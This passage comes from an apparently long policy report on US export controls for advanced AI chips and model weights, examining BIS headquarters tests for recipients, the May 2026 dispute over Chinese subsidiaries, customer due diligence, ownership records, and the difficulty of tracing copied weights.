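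BIS could have required recipients to give notice before a change of control, and to delete the weights or obtain a license before completing the sale. This would have slowed acquisitions, and deletion is hard to verify. Manus told users that its separation from Meta would involve deleting some data going back to late December, according to AWP Alliance News' *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026), but an outsider cannot easily confirm that no copy of a deleted file survives. The notice would still be useful because it would come while the seller has a reason to cooperate.

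An eligible company can also sell its services to an ineligible customer without changing owners. The certification that AIA required from chip buyers limited such services only for training models covered by ECCN 4E091, as the eCFR text shows. BIS set no similar limit for weights. A London company could therefore receive an American model's weights and let a Chinese company use the model over a network.

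BIS deliberately left ordinary remote use uncontrolled, so this was an error only if the customer got something close to possession of the weights. A customer that can fine-tune the model or use it on a very large scale gets much more than one that asks occasional questions. BIS could have required holders of weights to identify such customers and refuse those from D:5 countries. But the American developer could have sold the same service directly from the United States without these limits, so a condition on foreign holders alone would only have moved the business to the United States.

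For chips, BIS has now put limits on large-scale computing services for companies from D:5 countries. The order for 440 systems in Megaspeed's records would be more than ten times the new threshold, even if each system held only eight Nvidia B200 chips.

### The May 2026 dispute over Chinese subsidiaries

In each of these cases, something about the recipient is unclear or has changed. In May 2026, US officials discovered that they disagreed about a much simpler case, a foreign subsidiary with an openly Chinese parent.

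The dispute became public after an anonymous memo dated 29 May, titled "The floodgates have quietly opened", circulated in Washington. Hawkins reports in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* that people outside the administration wrote it. They argued that Chinese companies could buy the most advanced AI chips without a license in most countries outside China. On Sunday 31 May, BIS said that a license was required for advanced chips going to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the company itself was located. In response to questions it had received, BIS said it was still enforcing this requirement.

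The doubt came from the way BIS had moved the requirement between sections of the EAR:

- **November 2023.** BIS put the restriction on Chinese companies abroad in section 744.23(a)(3). It covered both the most powerful AI chips (ECCN 3A090.a) and a less powerful group (3A090.b).
- **January 2025.** In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS moved the restriction on the more powerful chips to section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), where it became part of a license requirement for every customer in the world. The restriction on the less powerful chips stayed where it was.
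- **May 2025.** BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It did not say what this meant for Chinese companies outside the 45 countries that had been under the chip controls since 2023.

If BIS had stopped enforcing the whole worldwide requirement, no other provision would have restricted sales of the most powerful chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. The restriction on weaker chips would have remained, with the absurd result that an exporter would have needed a license to send the subsidiary the weaker chips but not the stronger ones.

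A BIS official told Hawkins that no gap had ever existed and that anyone who had sold such chips without a license had broken the law. Other officials and some export-control specialists thought the sales had been legal until BIS issued its statement. The memo also mentioned a written BIS opinion from spring 2026 confirming that exporters needed no license, but gave no evidence of it. The BIS official called the claim false. The official said the agency was reviewing its records when asked whether BIS had confirmed the gap in any other written communication.

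BIS has the better argument about the law. The requirement remained in section 742.6 throughout, and an agency does not repeal a rule by announcing that it will not enforce it. *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, also treats the 2023 requirement as fully in force. But by the same reasoning, exporters legally needed a license to sell the chips to a British company in London, and everyone understood that BIS was not enforcing that requirement. Companies therefore had to work out which part of a single paragraph BIS still meant to enforce. BIS gave them no public answer for a year, so the officials who saw a gap had good reason to worry.

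It is unclear how many chips Chinese companies obtained this way. One industry source told Freifeld and Potkin, of Reuters, that the number was in the hundreds of thousands. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought Chinese companies had very likely bought the chips in large numbers. But Hawkins reported that it was unclear whether any such sales had happened. Some exporters had continued to apply for licenses, including for shipments to Alibaba in Malaysia.

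Nvidia itself could not have used the gap, because the Commerce Department had sent it a letter requiring a license for these customers. The companies that build Nvidia's chips into servers are not known to have received such a letter, and most buyers get the chips in servers. Nvidia called the supposed loophole a "social media story" and said its partners had always acted as if a license was necessary.

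BIS also allowed data-center operators acting in good faith to keep using their chips. Baker McKenzie reads this as relief from General Prohibition 10, which bars people from using or servicing items they know were exported illegally. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, infers that American companies had sold chips to Chinese companies illegally. That is plausible, since lawful buyers would not have needed relief, but BIS may only have been reassuring operators who were unsure.

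McGuire and the memo both describe a second gap, in the rules for chip factories. BIS required TSMC and other manufacturers to check that they were not making advanced chips for Chinese front companies. Saif Khan, who worked on these rules in the Biden administration, argued that they depended legally on the AI Diffusion Rule, so BIS had arguably disabled them by not enforcing the Diffusion Rule. BIS denied this too. The concern was realistic because in 2024 TSMC had made millions of processors for a company that passed them to Huawei in China. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS tightened the factory rules in November 2026.

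BIS could have avoided the dispute by keeping the restriction on Chinese companies in its own section when it created the worldwide requirement. The two would have overlapped, but removing one would have left the other in place. For weights, BIS never wrote a separate restriction on sending them to Chinese companies, so none remained when it dropped the general requirement.

### Safe recipients that fail

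A Swiss bank could have built a data center that met all of AIA's storage conditions and still not qualified for the exception, because its headquarters was in Zurich. BIS would also have presumed denial of any license application to send the bank the weights.

Companies in allied countries also failed if their parent company was headquartered in a country that was not listed. Jaguar Land Rover is a carmaker headquartered in Britain, but it belongs to the Indian group Tata. India was not listed, so Jaguar Land Rover would have failed BIS's stated test for weights even if its engineers had kept the weights in England and no one in India had access to them.

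Volvo Cars is a harder case. It is headquartered in Sweden, but the Chinese group Geely owns most of it. It would not have qualified for AIA, and suppliers also need a license to send it advanced chips. Whether these restrictions are a mistake depends on how much influence Geely has over Volvo's computer systems, which the headquarters test does not consider. An outsider might see a Swedish company that obeys Swedish law, while BIS might see a Chinese group that can replace Volvo's managers.

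The US Defense Department handles foreign ownership more flexibly. An American contractor with a foreign owner can still do classified work under a proxy agreement, in which government-approved US citizens run the company and the owner gives up most of its control. BIS could have offered subsidiaries in allied countries a similar arrangement for weights, with local directors in charge of security and no access for the parent. The government would have had to approve the directors and inspect the company regularly, which would be reasonable for a few dozen holders of a frontier model but not for thousands of chip buyers.

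For companies like the Swiss bank, a simpler amendment would have replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review if the company met the storage conditions and had no owner from a D:5 country. Officials could still have refused a license, but the headquarters test would have determined only who needed one, rather than who could in practice receive the weights.

### Whether simplicity is worth the errors

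The main defense of a headquarters test is that it is easy to apply and predictable. Companies explained why this matters in comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) 2022 chip rules, which BIS summarized in 2023. One warned that smaller companies would either break complicated rules without knowing it or refuse legitimate business to be safe. Another thought that simpler controls would achieve more. BIS denied that only a few experts could understand the rules, but it simplified some of the calculations. The comments concerned technical chip controls more than ownership, but the argument applies to both.

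It is a good argument for ordinary recipients, since reviewing them in detail would waste time. But the test is easy to apply mainly to companies that nobody is worried about. For a company like Megaspeed, the exporter has to investigate individuals, loans and holding companies, and may still not reach a firm answer. The May 2026 dispute also weakens the claim of predictability, because exporters could not tell whether the requirement still applied, even though officials agreed on what a Chinese parent was.

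The case for a more detailed review depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose that reviewing each recipient costs c, there are N recipients, and the reviews catch k wrong recipients that the simple test would have missed. If each wrong recipient would cause damage D, the reviews are worthwhile when

k × D > N × c.

Suppose that reviewing 1,000 recipients costs $50,000 each and catches four extra wrong recipients. The reviews are worthwhile if each mistake would cause more than $12.5 million in damage, so the answer depends on the item. A mistaken sale of a few servers may cause less damage than this. The weights of a frontier model cost far more than $12.5 million to produce, and nobody can recall them once they leak.

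BIS therefore chose the wrong item when it required a certification under AIA only for chips, because mistakes with weights are worse and there would have been far fewer recipients to check. Of the possible amendments, requiring a statement of ownership and notice before a sale would have offered the most protection for the least trouble. Counting former headquarters is harder to justify, because it would treat companies that have really left China the same as those that have only moved an office.

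## Checking and enforcing a headquarters test

Even a well-worded headquarters test depends on what an exporter can find out about its customer. The exporter decides whether a recipient passes, usually without asking BIS, and BIS may never review the decision. If the item is a chip, BIS can later compare the exporter's account with shipping records and look for the hardware. With model weights, BIS would have had to rely mostly on the companies' own records.

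### How an exporter checks a customer

Suppose a German data-center operator orders advanced chips and plans to rent 1,000 H100s to Halyard, the invented cloud company that is registered in the Cayman Islands, run from Singapore and 45 percent owned by a Chinese group. That is 15.8 million TPP, which is above the threshold in the November 2026 rule. The exporter therefore needs a license if it knows that Halyard or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. A careful check would have five steps:

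1. The exporter identifies everyone who will own, operate or use the chips. The name on the order may be a distributor, or a company that the operator set up for one building. Since November the exporter also has to ask who will rent the computing power, which is how it learns about Halyard.
2. It traces Halyard's ownership upward until it reaches people or companies that nobody else controls. It asks for shareholder agreements as well as percentages, because an agreement with the Emirati fund could give the Chinese group control.
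3. It finds out where Halyard and any parent are headquartered. A registered address is easy to get but proves little. Better evidence would be where the senior officers work and where the board meets.
4. It files the documents with a dated note of its reasoning. BIS introduced the test in 2023 without defining its terms, so the exporter may have to explain later why it chose one reading over another.
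5. It watches for changes. The check describes Halyard on one day, and the Chinese group could buy another 6 percent the next. A contract can require the operator to report new owners and large new customers.

Morrison Foerster notes that BIS's data-center control applies only if the exporter has "knowledge" at the time of the transaction. An exporter that makes honest inquiries has probably not violated the control, even if its check misses a voting agreement that Halyard concealed.

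In AIA's paragraph on weights, BIS authorized transfers to companies headquartered in listed countries. An exporter's reasonable belief that a customer was headquartered in one was not enough, so an exporter deceived by its customer would still have needed a license. A permission like AIA therefore gives exporters a stronger reason to check than a restriction that depends on the exporter's knowledge.

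### What counts as knowledge

Under the EAR, an exporter's knowledge of a fact includes awareness that it is highly probable. The law firm Davis Polk, writing about banks, adds that the government can infer knowledge from willful blindness or conscious disregard of the facts.

BIS's guidance on this standard, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, allows a company to rely on what its customer tells it if the information that reaches the company contains no red flags. The company does not have to "go behind" the customer's statements unless the EAR expressly require it. So an ordinary customer's written statement that its ultimate parent is headquartered in Singapore would usually be enough.

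If there is a red flag, however, the exporter must ask questions and reconsider the whole transaction in light of the answers. It may go ahead if the answers explain the red flag. Otherwise, it should either refrain or submit the facts to BIS, for example in a license application. An exporter that proceeds anyway risks a finding that it knew about the violation.

Many of the red flags concern ordinary smuggling, such as a freight company listed as the final destination. Two are more useful for a headquarters test. One is an order whose ultimate owner or user is uncertain. BIS considers this especially significant for advanced chips because suppliers usually know who will use them. The other is a new customer whose senior managers overlap with those of a company on the Entity List.

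Exporters also may not avoid learning the answer. BIS calls this "self-blinding" and gives the example of telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing where a product will go. Such a policy would not protect the company and would usually count against it in an enforcement case.

What one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge, even if the compliance department never hears of it. This could matter in a case like Megaspeed's. Johnson recounts reports that Alice Huang helped to broker $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, although another person had owned Megaspeed since late 2023. When a supplier's staff negotiate with someone outside the official ownership chain, they learn who may be running the customer. That would be a reason to ask whether the customer has a Chinese parent, though it would not prove that it does.

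The guidance does not put a percentage on "high probability". A hypothetical example shows why a red flag should prompt questions before a refusal. Suppose 20 of 1,000 foreign data-center customers secretly have Chinese parent companies. Twelve of those 20 have nearly empty offices, and so do 59 of the other 980. Of the 71 customers with nearly empty offices, 12, or 17 percent, have a Chinese parent. That is far above the 2 percent rate among all customers, but most of the 71 still have no Chinese parent.

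Now suppose that six of the 12 and six of the 59 also refuse to name their owners. Half of the customers with both warning signs would then have a Chinese parent. An exporter that shipped to a customer with both signs without further inquiry would find it much harder to deny knowledge.

### Red flag 28 and cloud providers

In January 2025 BIS added red flag 28 to this guidance to warn cloud providers about helping companies based outside the listed countries to train controlled models. Most red flags describe something odd about a transaction, but this one applied to any such customer, including an honest company from Warsaw or Zurich.

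To apply it, the provider needed to know where the customer was headquartered and whether the model would be large enough for the entry to cover. It could estimate the model's size from its billing records. Reaching the entry's threshold of 10^26 operations would take 10,000 H100s about 290 days at 16-bit precision and 40 percent of full speed. No provider would overlook a customer of that size, but a customer could divide the training among three providers, each of which would see only about a third of the total. The entry's other threshold rose with the best published model and would not have appeared in any provider's records.

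The provider was then supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model, but BIS did not say what to do if the customer said no and downloaded the weights six months later. A provider could have watched for a very large download at the end of training, but the red flag did not call for that.

The question would still have had some value, because a customer that had answered it in writing could not easily claim later that it had never heard of the rule. Red flag 28 was never tested in practice, because BIS did not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and it no longer applied to anything once BIS deleted 4E091.

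### The due diligence BIS expects now

In the summary of its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security says data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence on their customers". That due diligence includes looking for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in Macau or a D:5 country.

That is broader than the headquarters test it supports. If a resident of Shenzhen owns 3 percent of Halyard, the stake does not make Halyard a Chinese company or create a license requirement. An exporter following the summary should still find out about it. This makes some sense, since a small stake can be the visible part of a larger arrangement. But the summary sets no minimum stake, and almost any publicly traded company may have a few shareholders in China.

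The summary also does not fit well with the older guidance, under which an exporter that sees no red flag can usually rely on what its customer says. An exporter that only collects a signed statement might satisfy the guidance but would hardly have performed robust due diligence. Cautious companies will probably follow the stricter standard. In June 2026, Crowell & Moring was already advising exporters to trace the ultimate beneficial owners of all their customers, wherever those customers operate.

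BIS has written one clearer duty, red flag 29, but it is not in force because BIS has suspended the Affiliates Rule that introduced it. Under red flag 29, an exporter that knows a foreign company has an owner on the Entity List must determine what percentage of the company that owner holds. If the exporter cannot, it must obtain any license that the owner's status would require, unless a license exception is available.

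BIS could write a similar duty for headquarters tests, so that an exporter of advanced chips would need a license whenever it could not identify the customer's ultimate parent. This would deal with many hidden owners, but it would also delay sales to some legitimate companies, especially those that investment funds own through several layers of partnerships.

The agency's experience with chip factories supports a stricter approach. In a January 2025 rule, BIS (2025) reported persistent attempts to evade its controls through intermediaries and shell companies. It also found that chip designers could misstate how powerful their chips were, and that contracts could prevent a factory from checking the design file. A front company called Sophgo passed TSMC's processors to Huawei, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar AI Chipmaker End User Restrictions Undermined by Loopholes*.

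BIS responded partly by relying on features a factory can verify, such as the manufacturing process and the number of transistors. Nobody can measure a customer's headquarters this way, so BIS gave headquarters a limited role in the same rule. Until 13 April 2026, a designer headquartered in Taiwan or a country in group A:1 or A:5 could count as "authorized" if it was located outside Macau and D:5 countries, had no ultimate parent headquartered in any of those places, and supplied information for the factory to report to BIS.

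After that date, the designer also had to apply to be approved by name, and its authorized status would end 180 days after it applied. BIS used the headquarters test to authorize companies temporarily while officials examined each one. It could have done the same for weights, which would have gone to far fewer recipients.

### What ownership records can prove

An exporter has several kinds of record to work with, and each answers a different part of the question.

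| Record | What it can help to establish | What it may not show |
|---|---|---|
| Company register | Place of incorporation, registered office and often the directors | Where managers work, or who stands behind a nominee shareholder |
| Beneficial-ownership record | The individuals who own or control the company | Where the companies in the chain have their headquarters |
| Annual accounts | The parent that the company itself recognizes | Changes since the accounts, or control that the company does not disclose |
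| Commercial database | Links between companies in different countries | Private agreements and recent sales |
| Customer's certification | Current owners, voting agreements and management | Anything the customer decides to hide |

A commercial database saves time but often draws on the same filings as the registers, so agreement between the two is weak confirmation. Screening services can also disagree about ownership, as the Semiconductor Industry Association has complained, so an exporter that uses only one may not discover that another has found a Chinese shareholder.

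Accurate records can also fail to show who runs a company. A correct search on Megaspeed would have found its registered owner but not who made the decisions. To learn that, an exporter would need evidence such as who negotiates contracts, who can approve payments and where those people work. A supplier selling billions of dollars' worth of chips can reasonably ask for this, but a distributor selling two servers probably cannot.

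Beneficial-ownership records identify people, which limits their use in headquarters tests because an individual in Beijing may not count as an "ultimate parent company".

### The end of ownership reporting by US companies

The United States has reduced its own records of company ownership. On 11 August 2026, the Treasury Department finalized a rule exempting American companies and individuals from reporting beneficial owners to its financial crimes unit, according to Reuters' *Trump administration finalizes ownership reporting exemption for US firms* (2026). The reporting requirements, which Congress established in a 2021 law against illicit finance, covered anyone who owned at least 25 percent of a company or had "substantial control" over it.

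Treasury will also delete the information that Americans have already reported. Foreign companies that have to report must still disclose their foreign owners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the change, saying it would give relief to millions of law-abiding business owners without compromising national security.

Three months later, BIS exempted American companies from its new license requirement for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, which made an American headquarters more valuable. Suppose someone in Shanghai forms a company in Delaware, rents a small office in Houston and orders chips for a site in Malaysia. Under the nerve center test, the company is not headquartered in the United States if its owner runs it from Shanghai. But the exporter may see only an American company with an American address, and the company no longer has to tell Treasury who owns it.

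A British company registered to do business in the United States may still have to report its foreign owners, although it cannot use the exemption in Malaysia. The federal government therefore collects less ownership information about the companies that its chip rule favors than about some that need a license.

The effect on exporters is probably small. Companies reported their owners to a government unit, not to a public register, so an exporter would have had to ask the customer anyway. Investigators lose more, because they could have used the records to check a suspicious claim of American headquarters.

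BIS could replace the lost ownership information where it matters most by requiring each report filed for the American exemption to name everyone who owns at least 25 percent of the recipient or controls it by other means. Only companies using the exemption would bear the burden, so Bessent's argument about millions of small businesses would not apply to a company ordering advanced chips for Malaysia.

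### Why copied weights are hard to trace

Exporters that use the exception for chip manufacturing, which BIS kept in November 2026, must be able to account for the controlled items entering and leaving each facility, and must update their records at least every six months. An auditor can use these records to track the hardware. If 1,000 chips arrive, 900 leave and only 80 are on the shelves, 20 are missing.

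The same ledger would not reveal a theft of weights, because it would still show one file received and one file on hand even if someone had made ten copies. Investigators would also have no customs declaration to compare with the recipient's records. A one-terabyte file can cross a border in less than 14 minutes at 10 billion bits per second, a fast but ordinary speed for a data-center connection.

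Weights have no serial number. A developer could add one by making tiny changes to each recipient's copy, which would let it trace a leaked file to the recipient. However, someone would first have to find the leaked file, and a thief could obscure the marks by compressing the model or training it further. A developer might also recognize its model from the answers a suspicious service gives, but not if the thief uses the model privately.

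A storage audit, like the yearly one under AIA's security conditions, could confirm that a facility's defenses worked and that only approved staff had access. An auditor could also count the copies the company disclosed. But inspecting a building in London cannot rule out another copy in Shenzhen.

Access logs could reveal more, because they can record who opened a file, when, from which device and how much data left the system. How well they expose a theft depends on how fast the data is copied. Suppose a service normally sends its users ten million answers a day of about 3,000 bytes each, or 30 gigabytes in total. If someone copies a one-terabyte model in one day, outgoing traffic rises to more than 34 times the usual level, which any competent monitoring system should catch.

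A patient thief could hide the copy in ordinary traffic. An extra 10 percent a day is 3 gigabytes, so the theft would take

1,000 ÷ 3 ≈ 333 days.

If the thief first compressed the file to a quarter of its size, copying it out would take about 83 days. Monitoring for sudden peaks in output might miss a transfer this slow, which is why AIA's storage conditions limited output rates as well as requiring logs. Neither measure would stop an administrator from leaving with a backup drive, although a good log might record that someone had made the backup.

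Logs are much less useful when the authorized recipient is the problem. If a Chinese group secretly controlled a Dublin company that held weights under AIA, the company's staff would have permission to open the files, so their activity would look normal, and the company would be keeping the logs. An outside auditor might still notice that the people instructing the Dublin administrators always signed in from Hangzhou. That would be good evidence of where the company was really run, though not of whether a copy of the weights had left Dublin.

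### Enforcement after a failed check

BIS calls industry a "front line of defense" in its guidance, and a headquarters test depends on industry more than most controls do. The exporter meets the customer, sees the contract and can refuse the sale. BIS usually needs a tip, an unusual pattern in trade records or a company's own admission before it has a reason to investigate.

Voluntary disclosures may become more important after the May 2026 dispute over Chinese subsidiaries. Crowell & Moring advised companies that might have sold chips to such subsidiaries without a license to consider disclosing the sales to BIS. But a company that never traced its customer's owners may not know it has anything to disclose.

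Banks are another possible source of information. Davis Polk explains that BIS expects financial institutions to investigate and screen for possible violations, and that a bank may be liable if it finances a transaction despite red flags. A bank that lends to a data-center company often knows who guaranteed the loan and who can replace the management, which exporters seldom know.

Penalties deter a company only if it expects investigators to catch it. If a sale would bring a profit of G, the chance of detection is p and the total cost of being caught is F, the sale is a bad bet when

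p × F > G.

If the profit is $10 million and the chance of detection is 5 percent, F must exceed $200 million. A large chipmaker could lose that much through fines, lost licenses and damage to its reputation. A shell company with no other business risks only what it owns, and its managers can start another one. Penalties therefore work better on the supplier than on a dishonest customer. For weights, the chance of detection is probably lower, so F would have to be higher.

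The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also put pressure on foreign governments, which may be able to demand ownership records that an American exporter cannot get. In the November rule, BIS threatened countries that tolerate evasion with a lower export-control status, import restrictions, and new license requirements for chips. It also mentioned the Entity List and temporary export bans for foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion. These threats could persuade Singapore or Malaysia to inspect more data centers, but they could also make a government less willing to report a problem it finds.

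BIS never enforced 4E091 or the exception from it, so no enforcement case has depended on the headquarters test for weights. The June 2026 letters to Anthropic applied to every foreign person, so the basic restriction was the same wherever a customer was headquartered. No court ruled on the letters.

The investigation of Megaspeed directly raises the headquarters question for chips, but it has not produced a public ruling on where the company was headquartered or who its ultimate parent was. Prosecutors might not need such a ruling, because if they could prove that someone knowingly sent the chips to China without a license, the destination alone would establish the violation. They would have to prove a Chinese headquarters or parent only if the case concerned chips that stayed in Southeast Asia.

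BIS also avoided the question when it put Megaspeed on the Entity List, because a listing applies no matter who owns the company. The listing was a quick way to stop further sales, but it left other exporters without an official example of how to decide where a company like Megaspeed is headquartered.
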